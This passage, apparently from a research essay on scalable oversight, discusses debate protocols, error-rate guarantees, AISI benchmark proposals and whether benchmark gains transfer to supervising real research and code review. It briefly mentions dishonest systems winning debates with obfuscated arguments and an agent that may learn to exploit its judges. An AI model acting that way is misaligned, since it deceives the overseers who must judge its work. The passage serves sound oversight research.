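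Mathematical guarantees don't remove the need for such measurements. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a protocol in which a person checks a model's claims. Its guarantees depend on upper limits for two error rates, which the developer has to supply for each application: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person carries out a check incorrectly. If these limits are 10% and 5%, a false claim gets past one check at most 15% of the time, and past three independent checks at most about 0.3% of the time. If they are instead 30% and 10%, the figure for three checks is 6.4%, about nineteen times higher. The guarantee is valid in both cases, so the developer has to measure the error rates on the target work to know which result to expect.

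### What AISI wants researchers to build

AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* asks for test problems that realistically resemble future alignment problems and on which larger models do no better than smaller ones, or do worse. Such problems would not become obsolete as quickly as MMLU did. They would also make it easier to tell whether an oversight method had helped or the models had improved.

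AISI also wants a benchmark for research advice, a task with no single right answer. It asks researchers to validate the benchmark and show that scores don't just rise with general progress from more computing power and training on checkable tasks. Validation is essential because scores based on random labels wouldn't rise with general progress either.

Two other proposals address specific weaknesses. One uses debate questions on which a dishonest system could win with obfuscated arguments. The other uses tasks in which the judge sees only some of an agent's actions, much as judges in the QuALITY debates saw only part of the story.

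AISI recommends starting human experiments with small trials, because earlier ones exposed flaws in the debate rules. Debaters in those trials won by using ambiguous language, so the researchers added cross-examination, which holds debaters to what they meant earlier. Later human experiments left it out. AISI also wants human trials of prover-estimator debate, in which one debater breaks a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. Buhl and colleagues had this protocol in mind for their safety case. AISI also suggests testing whether small changes to the inputs produce large changes in the outcome, since these protocols depend on that not happening. These are recommendations for research and don't yet provide evidence of transfer.

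### Benchmark gains as evidence for a mechanism

Until researchers run more of these tests, developers have to decide how much to rely on the existing benchmark results. The most favourable reading is that an experiment shows why a procedure works, and that the same cause should operate on other tasks. For example, a debate opponent who exposes a false claim about a story could also expose one about an experiment. Julian Michael, one of the researchers behind the human debates, comes closest to this view in *Empirical Progress on Debate*. He argues that if a protocol raises non-experts to expert level, this is evidence that experts using it could reliably supervise superhuman work.

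The case for transfer is strongest where researchers can see how oversight changed the result. On the programming problem "Construct a tree", the critic pointed out an error, the judge recalculated the bound, and the verdict changed. If a critic and judge can follow the same steps in code review, it is reasonable to expect some benefit there.

Several mechanisms can produce the same benchmark gain, and a procedure that mainly finds passages would help with different tasks than one that mainly exposes bad reasoning. Buhl and colleagues observed in 2025 that debate's gains had not carried over to settings with little or no information gap, though later results on code and puzzles are more encouraging. Michael warns that his group's results cover one domain, and he expects debate to need far more human feedback and investment before it works well.

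### Benchmark gains as a screen

A more cautious reading is that benchmark results can rule out an oversight method but can't show that it will work on harder tasks. Benchmark tasks are short and have clear answers, so a method that fails on them seems unlikely to succeed on harder work. Elasky and colleagues come closest to this position. They say they test a "narrower prerequisite" of the debate safety case, and they call transfer to fuzzier work a hypothesis.

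Some made-up probabilities show how a screen can be informative in one direction. Say that half of all candidate methods would work on the target, that 90% of those pass the benchmark, and that 60% of the others pass too. Passing raises the chance that a method works from 50% to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%

while failing lowers it to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 20%

Good methods may fail a test for reasons unrelated to the target work. If only 60% of good methods passed, the developer would learn nothing from the result. A developer who had used the closed tasks of the 2024 nine-task study as a screen might have abandoned debate before the more successful critic experiments of 2026. A failed test should therefore count against the version tested, and against the whole method only if the cause of the failure would also be present in the target work.

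### Benchmark gains as irrelevant to the target

The most sceptical view is that benchmark results have no bearing on oversight of research, code review or agentic work. The best argument for it is that these tasks are dangerous because people may misjudge them without noticing, and researchers leave such tasks out when they choose questions with a reliable answer key. More benchmark data would then only measure more precisely how judges perform on the tasks that matter least.

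Bowkis and colleagues come closest to this view, because they think some errors in alignment research may escape every reviewer. But they don't fully hold it, since they recommend experiments on stand-in tasks with known answers, which would be pointless if the results had no bearing on the real tasks.

The sceptical reading is right about error rates, since no current evidence lets us convert an error rate on QuALITY or GPQA into one for research papers. But it goes too far if it dismisses all benchmark evidence. If a judge favours longer critiques of mathematics, for example, developers have good reason to check whether it also favours longer critiques of research. The screening reading seems to fit the present evidence best, as long as developers ask why a method failed before they reject it.

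### Two sentences for a safety case

A developer could defend this sentence:

> "On 976 programming-contest problems, adding a critic raised a Qwen3.5-35B judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 14 points over consultancy, so the developer chose to try the critic on its own code reviews."

It specifies the task, the judge, the comparison and the size of the gain. It uses the benchmark only to choose what to test next, so the safety case still needs the trial results.

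The developer could not defend this one:

> "Judges of debates about short stories were right 88% of the time, so they will approve no more than 12% of the research agent's flawed papers."

This inference uses an error rate from two-option questions about fiction as the approval rate for single papers written by an agent that may have learned to exploit its judges. To support a figure like 12%, the developer would need to plant realistic flaws in the trained agent's own papers and count how many of those papers the judges approve.
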